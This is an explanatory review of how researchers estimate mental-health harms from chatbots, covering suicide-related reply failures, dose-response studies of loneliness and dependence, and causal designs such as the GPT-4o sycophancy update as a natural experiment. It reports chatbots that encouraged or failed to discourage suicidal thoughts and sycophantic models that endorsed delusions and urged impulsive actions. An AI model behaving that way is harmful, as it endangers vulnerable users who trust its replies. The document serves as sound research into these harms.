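Mengesha and colleagues use OpenAI's figures to ask whether chatbots are becoming more or less dangerous for people who talk to them about suicide. Their method starts with a *monitoring question*, which must specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods and compares how much each grew.

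The estimates can come from a direct measurement, such as a register of vehicle crashes, or from several partial sources combined. Without either, experts can suggest a plausible range. If that range is so wide that its top is more than 100 times its bottom, the analyst should decline to answer. Otherwise the two trends place the problem in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
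|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A fifth category, "unclassifiable", is for trends that are too flat or uncertain to call. When the researchers tried the method on AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams, both came out unclassifiable.

For chatbots, they compared 2024 with 2025 by asking how many conversations each year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The answer is a count of bad replies, not injured people, so it isn't a number of cases in the medical sense.

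The first source for a minimum count of harms was the AI Incident Database. Software picked out the matching entries and estimated how many harms each described. For 2024, it found two entries, each about one person's suicide, and counted two harms. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

Two of those 12 entries produced almost the whole increase. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other was an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The software had turned each broad story into thousands of separate harms. OpenAI's statement also can't be used to answer the monitoring question, which is about how chatbots replied, because it was about what users wrote. The 2025 figure is therefore a poor minimum, since a minimum should include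 only recorded harms.

For their main estimate, the researchers multiplied several published figures:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025) and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up for other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million US weekly users to about 243 million.
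3. They assumed that 0.15% of those users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, as in OpenAI's estimate.
4. They assumed that chatbots replied badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
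| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad replies per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.55 |

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is right.) The category is therefore "mitigating". The researchers allowed for harm estimates being off by a factor of two and exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, which gave weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

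The number of bad replies rose by 1.6 million even though this case is classed as "mitigating." Mengesha and colleagues say that harm in this category can still be large and growing. They also say that a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent, which their estimate does not do.

The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are much less reliable than they look. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary use as in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

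A constant error like that would not change the trend, which is the best reason to compare two years instead of trusting either total. But the error may not be constant. Suppose chatbots replied badly to 2% of ordinary conversations about suicide in both years and improved only on the hard tests. Then harm per conversation would not have fallen, and the total would have tripled.

There is some evidence that the improvement was real. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in live traffic after its updates, which is close to the fall from 20% to 8% in the last step of the calculation. But this estimate comes from the company that makes the product, and it covers only the end of 2025. There is no similar estimate to check the earlier and larger fall, from 60% to 20%.

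The assumption that 0.15% of users discuss suicide each week is weak too. OpenAI published that figure in October 2025, but the calculation applies it to every week since January 2024 and to every company's chatbot. The tripling of exposure therefore reflects only the growth in users. If early users were mostly programmers and later ones more often came for comfort, conversations about suicide more than tripled. The rate on Character.AI could also differ a lot from ChatGPT's, since many of its users are teenagers and its characters are designed to agree with users.

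The incident database and the researchers' main estimate both point upwards, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring. But this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both draw on OpenAI's October statement. The statement is one of the two large entries in the database and the source of the 0.15% used in the main estimate.

Comparing whole years hides changes within each year. If the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 caused a sharp rise in bad replies, this estimate would not show it, because it uses an assumed failure rate of 60% for the whole period from January 2024 to July 2025. Monthly figures from live traffic would be far more useful, but only the companies could produce them.

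### Six phases and a test on self-driving cars

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments often had to act on incomplete case counts, so health agencies described the outbreak in phases such as acceleration, peak and decline. Abraham and colleagues propose something similar for AI incidents, with six phases:

1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody was looking.
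2. *Rare occurrence*: incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: incidents have settled at a high rate.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. *Rare and mitigated*: incidents are few and mild because the controls work.

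A government could match its response to the phase, for example by watching closely when incidents are rare and requiring audits once they are endemic. To work out the phase, the researchers correct the incident count for late reporting, divide it by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention.

They tested this on self-driving cars because California has unusually good data on them. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers could assign each month one phase based on the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on news, and another based on the mandatory reports, then check whether the two agreed.

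The phases of the two series matched in only 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, barely above 0, which means chance agreement. The monthly totals were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Slow news coverage does not explain this, because shifting the two series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant match.

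Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents. The method assigned those months "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appeared in the mandatory data. All 13 matches fell in the other 39 months, where about eight would be expected by chance. So even when journalists were covering incidents, their coverage was a poor guide to the phase.

The mileage data made it possible to calculate an incident rate, which neither count could provide. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, so it does not prove that the cars became safer.

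Abraham and colleagues then read the database entries themselves, leaving out Teslas because a human was supervising them. They identified the main turning points as Waymo's arrival in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They conclude that experts can find changes that the statistics miss, and the conference abstract describes the framework as a way to structure expert judgment, not replace it. The conclusion is reasonable, but the test was not blind, since the same researchers had analysed the mandatory reports. The turning points also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, so they do not show that any car became more dangerous.

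Chatbot harms would probably be harder to track this way than car crashes, because a crash happens at a specific time and place, while a delusion may take months to develop and longer to reach a newspaper. A model using only the news articles that Chung and colleagues collected would show no harms from late 2022 until September 2025 and then a sudden outbreak, although many of the harms reported to the Human Line Project began that spring and summer. Researchers also have no mandatory reports for chatbots, like California's, that they could use to detect the mistake.

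Knowing the phase also helps little if nobody can act on it. The researchers contrast self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Uber suspended its self-driving tests immediately after a fatal crash in 2018. The researchers estimate that deepfake incidents have remained elevated since March 2022, and no company can recall software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. The most popular chatbots are more like the cars, because a handful of companies run them and can change a model for all its users within days.

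## Dose and response

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week and someone who talks to Replika until four every morning count equally in a rate of harm per user, but their *dose*, or amount of exposure, is very different. A dose-response curve shows how the risk or severity of a harm changes as the dose rises. Drug researchers draw one by giving different groups different amounts of a drug. A regulator who wanted to cap chatbot use at an hour a day would need to know the shape of the curve, and would first have to decide how to measure dose.

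### Shapes of the curve

The simplest dose-response curve is a straight line, on which every extra hour adds the same risk. Regulators assume this for low doses of radiation. If chatbots worked this way, no amount of use would be entirely safe, and any time limit would be a compromise between harm and usefulness. A limit might also miss most of the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that each daily hour of use caused one case per 100,000 users. A hundred million people who chatted for half an hour a day would have 500 cases, while a million people who chatted for eight hours a day would have 80. A two-hour daily limit would prevent only 60 of the 580 cases.

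Other exposures cause harm only above a threshold. Paracetamol is safe for most adults at the recommended dose but damages the liver in overdose. A limit just below such a threshold would prevent nearly all the harm, and a stricter one would prevent little more. But people may have different thresholds. If one hour of chatbot use is too much for a man in early psychosis and ten hours are harmless for his sister, the average curve for many such people will rise smoothly and show no threshold.

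A third possibility is that small amounts help and large amounts harm, as with vitamin A. Parikh and colleagues suggest that AI may follow this pattern. If so, a limit set too low could do harm by preventing conversations that help people.

### What to count as a dose

A milligram of a drug is the same for everyone who takes it. Chatbot use has no such unit, and each candidate leaves something out:

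| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | Time taken from sleep, work or other people | What the conversation was about |
| Number of messages | How much the user and the chatbot exchange | The difference between a one-word message and a page |
| Length of a single conversation | How long the chatbot has been building on the same ideas | Heavy use split into many short chats |
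| Time of day | Use that may replace sleep | Whether the user would have been awake anyway |
| Emotional content | Confiding, distress and affection | Delusions that the user discusses in a calm, technical tone |
| Sycophancy of the replies | How often the chatbot endorses what the user says | Whether the endorsed claim is dangerous |

An hour of coding help is a different exposure from an hour of companionship. A programmer can check replies about a bug by running the program. Someone who tells a companion chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him gets replies about his own life and has no comparable way to check them. He also has more opportunity to become attached to the chatbot, and the conversation may replace one with a friend who would have disagreed.

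Researchers should measure AI use for each purpose instead of assuming that some purposes, such as coding, count as a dose of zero. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall frequency of AI use and depressive symptoms, but it did find associations with particular purposes. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship, writing or programming had slightly more. The association with programming was, if anything, a little stronger than the one with companionship. This is weak evidence that coding with AI is bad for anyone, because students who need help with an assignment may already be under stress.

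Some researchers also treat emotional dependence as part of the exposure. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study in Guangzhou, linked companionship use to less loneliness. Among companionship users, however, greater dependence was associated with more loneliness, even after adjustment for frequency of use. Distinguishing dependence from use is helpful to clinicians, but treating dependence as the dose would make the argument circular, because dependence is one of the harms that a dose-response study is meant to explain.

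Time spent using AI is hard to measure through self-reports. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid one group of ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and another to do so for one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages or minutes. Part of the reported gap may be real, since the records covered only ChatGPT and fewer people supplied them. People who have just been paid to give up AI may also like to think they now use it less.

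Random errors in self-reported use usually flatten a dose-response curve, because they misclassify some light users as heavy and some heavy users as light. If lonely people overestimate their use more than others do, the errors make the curve for loneliness steeper. Company logs avoid both problems but cover only one product at a time, which is one reason to collect self-reports as well.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

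In the best-known experiment on chatbot use and loneliness, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

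Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot and what to discuss with it, but they chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes requested. ChatGPT's records showed an average of 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from one minute to 28.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, participants who used the neutral voice ended the month 0.04 points lower than those who typed, and those who used the engaging voice ended 0.03 points lower. Both voice groups were also slightly less dependent. Participants who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but less dependent. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent, so they do not rest on random assignment alone. Participants spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4), so the adjustment removes part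 of any effect the voice had.

Participants chose how long to talk each day, and those who talked for longer finished the study lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. The association looks like a dose-response curve and was strongest for dependence. The small advantage of voice over text also faded among heavier users.

Random assignment doesn't support this second set of results, because the researchers didn't assign people to different amounts of daily use, such as five minutes or an hour. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but a woman whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month, and Fang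 and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Averages also hide the people of most concern. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection.

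### Changing the chatbot instead of the time

Researchers can control the dose more precisely by altering the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship, for instance by joking, describing feelings and showing interest in the user. They added an adjustable pattern to the model's internal calculations, with five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

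People with the warmer settings became more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations was about six points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people with the colder settings, and their wish for future AI companionship rose by a similar amount. But attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where many people seem to have found the chatbot off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about +0.3. A rule that made an extremely warm chatbot moderately warm could therefore increase attachment, whereas limits on alcohol or radiation are expected to reduce harm by lowering the dose.

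The warmer chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that can precede addiction. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers calculated a *number needed to harm* of 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would develop the pattern. For warm chatbots discussing emotional topics, compared with cold ones discussing politics, the number was 11. "Harm" is a strong word here, since the researchers identified the pattern from participants' ratings over a month and it is not a diagnosis.

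Participants' mental health barely changed. Warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05), and there was no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

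The study also compared amounts of exposure, using a separate trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation and took a survey a month later. When given the option of saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, people who had used it for a month had twice the odds of doing so compared with people who had one conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the one between warm and cold chatbots. It suggests that people who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit more than they were harmed, because after a month they felt no worse than those who had a single conversation, while those who discussed politics felt better.

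A chatbot's sycophancy can also be treated as a dose. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group but enjoyed it slightly less, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Someone recording only minutes of chatbot use would have assigned both groups the same dose. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Many users may therefore choose a larger dose of sycophancy if companies let them pick a chatbot's personality.

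Zhao and colleagues instead removed the exposure. Their 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in people who gave up AI for 14 days than in those who gave it up for one, and the 14-day group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. These results are a reason to take practical use seriously, but participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group.

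The people who gained most from stopping were those who had held a ChatGPT account longest, not those who used it for the most minutes per day. Cumulative exposure may therefore matter more than the daily dose, much as researchers measure smoking in pack-years as well as cigarettes per day. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

### Surveys of heavier users

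Surveys can cover the doses people take in ordinary life, including ones no experimenter would assign. The largest on depression, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), covered 20,847 people in April and May 2025. It measured depression with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income and similar factors, people who used AI daily scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than those who never did.

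Perlis and colleagues found that daily AI users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Depression was associated with personal use but not with use for work or school. The researchers say their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as the reverse. If depression rose steadily with use, the heaviest users would have the highest levels, but the figures for the two heaviest-use groups are too close together, given their margins of error, to show whether the curve levels off, falls or keeps rising. Frequency is also a rough measure of dose, because "every day" could mean one question or six hours of conversation.

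The main evidence on psychotic experiences is *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 that included a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis. A high score suggests that someone needs a proper assessment, not that they are ill. Among the 846 who had used AI, 22% of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. High scorers were also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations on a day when they used it. The share whose sessions usually lasted more than 30 minutes hardly differed (13% and 10%), so a survey that measured dose only by session length would have found no clear association.

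Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. The survey had four rounds, four months apart, and 979 people completed them all, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company and advice, and people who increased this use went on to feel more isolated. The second finding depends on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected.

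For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no direct association with their well-being a year later. Those who were still deeply involved at the second survey had lower well-being, and less time with other people accounted for most of the difference. However, the researchers measured involvement, time with people and well-being in that same survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots had replaced friends or people had turned to chatbots because they already lacked company. They also lost 63% of the original participants, whose later well-being is unknown.

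Studies conflict on whether lonely users benefit most from chatbots or face the greatest risk. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which users of companion chatbots reported better well-being than non-users, especially if they were lonely. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the opposite in people with few friends who sought emotional support from companion chatbots. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study of Chinese vocational students, found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later, but also more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

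### How loneliness can imitate a dose-response curve

Epidemiologists often suspect that an exposure causes a harm when more exposure goes with more harm. Heavy smokers get more lung cancer than light smokers, which is hard to explain unless smoking causes it. The argument is weaker for chatbots because the supposed harm is also a reason to use them.

In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 chatbot users were lonely before they started, and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others.

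| Daily use | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 400 | 4,800 | 8% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 600 | 2,400 | 20% |
| Over an hour | 1,000 | 800 | 56% |

In this table, the share of lonely people rises steeply with use, although chatting made no one lonelier. A time limit based on it would cut the use of 1,000 lonely people without making any of them less lonely, and it might take away something that comforted them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would remove the pattern here because nobody's loneliness changes. In real populations, loneliness changes over time and questionnaires measure it imperfectly, so adjustment usually leaves part of the false dose-response pattern in place. Random assignment is the surest way to remove it.

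The same kind of sorting can produce a false benefit at low doses. Moderate drinkers long appeared to outlive non-drinkers, partly because some non-drinkers had quit when they fell ill. People who don't use chatbots may also include some who stopped after a bad experience. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using the service. If researchers counted them as unexposed, any lasting harm from the service would show up among non-users and make light use look healthy by comparison.

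### What is known about safe levels

Nobody has established a safe daily amount of chatbot use for adults or children. The experiments suggest that five to ten minutes a day for a month has little effect on the average adult's mental health, but many people use chatbots for far longer. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, 5.5% said they regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI. No experiment has assigned people to that much use, so any safe limit between ten minutes and several hours would be a guess.

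Some evidence suggests a benefit at low doses. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. But in a later experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, researchers randomly assigned university students to a supportive chatbot, a journal or conversations with another student. Loneliness fell most in those who talked to a fellow student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

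These short-term benefits and the poorer well-being of heavy users were observed in different people, using different products, over different timescales. They therefore don't show that a single dose-response curve runs from benefit at low use to harm at high use.

None of these experiments can detect the gravest harms. If 20 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychosis each year, as in the earlier invented example, Fang and colleagues could have expected 0.015 cases among 981 people in four weeks. They would have had to run the study 66 times to expect one case, whether or not a chatbot caused it. Finding no cases would not be reassuring, because by a standard statistical rule, zero cases among 981 people is compatible with a true risk of up to about 1 in 330 over the four weeks. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 3.7 million people.

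Researchers would need to follow about 118,000 chatbot users and 118,000 non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that psychosis rate. Smaller studies can measure more common precursors, such as lost sleep or growing attachment to a chatbot, but nobody yet knows how well these predict psychosis or suicide.

Trials are limited by dose as well as size. Participants talk for a few minutes about topics that the researchers have set or approved, and Kirk and colleagues monitored theirs throughout for signs of distress. The people in the case reports often talked alone for hours, at night, about beliefs that the chatbot endorsed. The model also matters. Fang and colleagues published their results before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, so five minutes with ChatGPT that month may have been a different dose from five minutes in their study.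 A trial that assigned people with early signs of psychosis to long nightly conversations with a sycophantic chatbot would come closer to the reported cases, but no ethics committee should approve it.

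## Testing whether chatbots cause the harm

Since the most direct trial would be unethical, researchers have to study people who chose their own level of use. If the heaviest users are the most ill, the chatbot may have caused the illness or made it worse. The illness may instead have led people to use the chatbot more (reverse causation), or a third factor, such as losing a job, may have contributed to both (confounding).

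Both rival explanations are realistic. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that people with emerging psychosis may seek out AI companionship. Age could be a third factor. Schizophrenia often begins to develop in adolescence and early adulthood, which is also when people use generative AI most, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Many people would therefore become ill during years of heavy use even if chatbots were harmless. The explanations can also combine, if illness leads people to chat more and the conversations then make the illness worse.

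### Comparing people with themselves

The *self-controlled case series*, which Farrington introduced in 1995 to study vaccines, can rule out some of these alternatives. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, it became widely known when researchers used it to examine whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism. The method includes only people who had the harmful event, and compares how often the event happened while they were exposed with how often it happened at other times. Their genes and childhoods are the same in both periods, so these cannot explain a difference. The method also needs no group of non-users, who may differ from users in many ways.

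In an invented example, 40 people each have one psychiatric crisis in a year that includes two months of heavy chatbot use. Sixteen of the crises fall in those two months and 24 in the other ten:

rate ratio = (16/2) / (24/10) = 8 / 2.4 = 3.3

Crises were 3.3 times as frequent during heavy use. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.8 to 6.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

But the ratio could be 3.3 even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that sleeplessness and racing thoughts led 11 of the 40 people to start chatting heavily, and their crises followed within two months. The other 29 used chatbots heavily for unrelated reasons, such as an exam. About a sixth of their crises, or five, would fall in their two months of heavy use by chance. Added to the first 11, that again makes 16.

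The method assumes that the event does not affect later exposure. This assumption can fail with vaccines too. *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* explains that doctors may delay a child's measles vaccination after a convulsion. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found fewer hospital admissions in the 28 days before vaccination, probably because ill people postponed it, and treated those days as a separate period. A separate period would not solve the problem in the chatbot example, where early symptoms increase use and the crisis comes afterwards.

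A crisis can also change how much someone uses a chatbot later. The ratio will be too low if patients chat more after leaving hospital, and too high if they stop using chatbots. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* describes both kinds of error.

The method works best for exposures that come and go and events that start abruptly, according to *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*. It could suit suicide attempts, but not dependence, which develops gradually. Someone who chats for five hours every day has no unexposed period for comparison. The method also assumes that the event does not cut short the observation period, as *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* sets out, so deaths by suicide are difficult to study this way. It does not control for causes that change during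 the year, such as a breakup that leads to both heavy chatting and a crisis.

### What chat logs could add

Chat logs could show whether the delusions or the heavy use came first. Suppose that nine of the 16 people whose crises fell in the heavy months had typed about their delusions before the heavy use began. If researchers date each illness from its first sign instead of the crisis, those nine move into the other ten months. That leaves seven onsets in the heavy months and 33 outside them. The ratio falls to (7/2)/(33/10), or 1.1, so the heavy use no longer appears to have started these illnesses.

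A chatbot could worsen symptoms that it did not cause. In the Vanderbilt records, chatbots more often amplified existing symptoms than set off new ones, so a study that counted only new symptoms would miss the more common kind of reported harm. Raters could score each week how firmly a user holds a belief and check whether conviction rises after the chatbot endorses that belief. They would also have to consider that a user who writes with more conviction may get more endorsement.

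Moore et al. (2026) examined chat logs from people who reported delusional spirals. The vast majority of the logs came from users of GPT-4o, according to Futurism's *Crunching Numbers*. These logs can show how a spiral develops. To find out why some users spiral and others don't, researchers would also need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, because a chatbot may have flattered them just as much.

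### Imitating a trial nobody can run

With *target trial emulation*, researchers write the protocol of the randomized trial they would ideally run, then imitate each part as closely as they can with data on people who made their own choices. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* lists the parts, which include who is eligible, what the groups do and when follow-up starts. Parikh and colleagues recommend the approach for AI. A study of companion chatbots and psychosis might look like this:

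| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Closest imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 18 to 25, no past psychosis, no past use of companion chatbots | The same, checked in health records and app accounts |
| Groups | Start a companion chatbot, or start a language-learning app | People who chose to start one or the other |
| Assignment | Random | Personal choice, with adjustment for earlier distress, sleep and drug use |
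| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Day of first use |
| Outcome | First psychosis, diagnosed by a psychiatrist who does not know the group | First psychosis in health records |
| Analysis | Everyone stays in their assigned group, even if they quit | Everyone stays in the group they first chose, even if they quit |

Writing the protocol first prevents some mistakes. For example, a researcher who compared non-users with people who had used a companion chatbot for a full year would leave out anyone who became psychotic in the third month and stopped using it, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Following users from their first day keeps those people in the count.

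The comparison with a language-learning app is also deliberate, since both groups have just decided to try something new on their phones. But people often turn to companion chatbots because they are lonely or distressed, and few people start learning a language for that reason. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding, so even the word "emulation" may be too strong. The criticism applies strongly here because health records seldom show how distressed someone was before first seeing a doctor.

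### GPT-4o as a natural experiment

In a *natural experiment*, an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. A model update can do this for millions of users at once. If illness rises after an update, reverse causation probably doesn't explain the increase, because users' symptoms did not determine when the company changed the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made the model much more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the process took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In August 2025 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default for paying users, and OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o.

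The April update did not last long enough to be a good test. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the invented rate of 20 first psychoses per 100,000 people a year, about 1,100 of them would become psychotic in any four days. If the update had doubled that risk while it was live, it would have caused about 1,100 more cases, but no single hospital would have noticed the increase because the cases would have been scattered around the world and probably diagnosed weeks or months later.

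The whole period after GPT-4o's release is long enough to study, but many other things changed during it. In the Vanderbilt study, Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of 28 cases of AI psychosis were documented after the release. That period makes up about 57% of the study window, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

Growth in use could easily explain why 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release, however. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 900 million in February 2026. If use grew steadily from zero in late 2022 to the first figure, and then steadily to the second, almost 90% of all use in the study window came after the release. On that basis alone, about 25 of the 28 cases would be expected to fall after it. This calculation is rough because it uses worldwide figures, and ChatGPT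 appears by name in the records of only 15 of the cases. Still, the 24 cases are no evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous than earlier models. Doctors had also become more likely to record chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

The Human Line Project reports are similarly ambiguous. Most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025, and Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in the same month as the sycophantic update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT (2026)* reports that OpenAI also made ChatGPT's voice more expressive in June, including when it conveyed empathy. Even if one of these changes caused harm, we couldn't tell which one from the dates.

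Use was growing too, from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million in October, but publicity grew much faster. Monthly views of an article by Østergaard, who had warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions, rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, a jump that PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* links to news coverage. An update that was live for about four days also doesn't easily explain a cluster lasting six months, unless its effects persisted or the versions before and after it were also harmful.

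A better test would compare ChatGPT with other chatbots. Suppose the number of harms beginning each month rises from 20 to 60 among ChatGPT users and from 10 to 20 among users of other chatbots (invented figures). If growth and publicity affected both groups equally, they would explain a doubling, and something particular to ChatGPT would explain the remaining factor of 1.5. But news stories that named ChatGPT would have prompted its users to report more, so publicity probably did not affect the two groups equally.

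OpenAI could have run a much stronger test. Before the April update, it ran A/B tests that gave the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. OpenAI could also have compared how many people in each group showed signs of psychosis or mania in their chats. If 0.07% normally do so in a week, a test with about 620,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth. That would be a large study for a university, but each group would have been only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users at the time. A rise would not prove that the update caused new cases, because a more agreeable chatbot might only encourage people who were already delusional to write about their delusions more.

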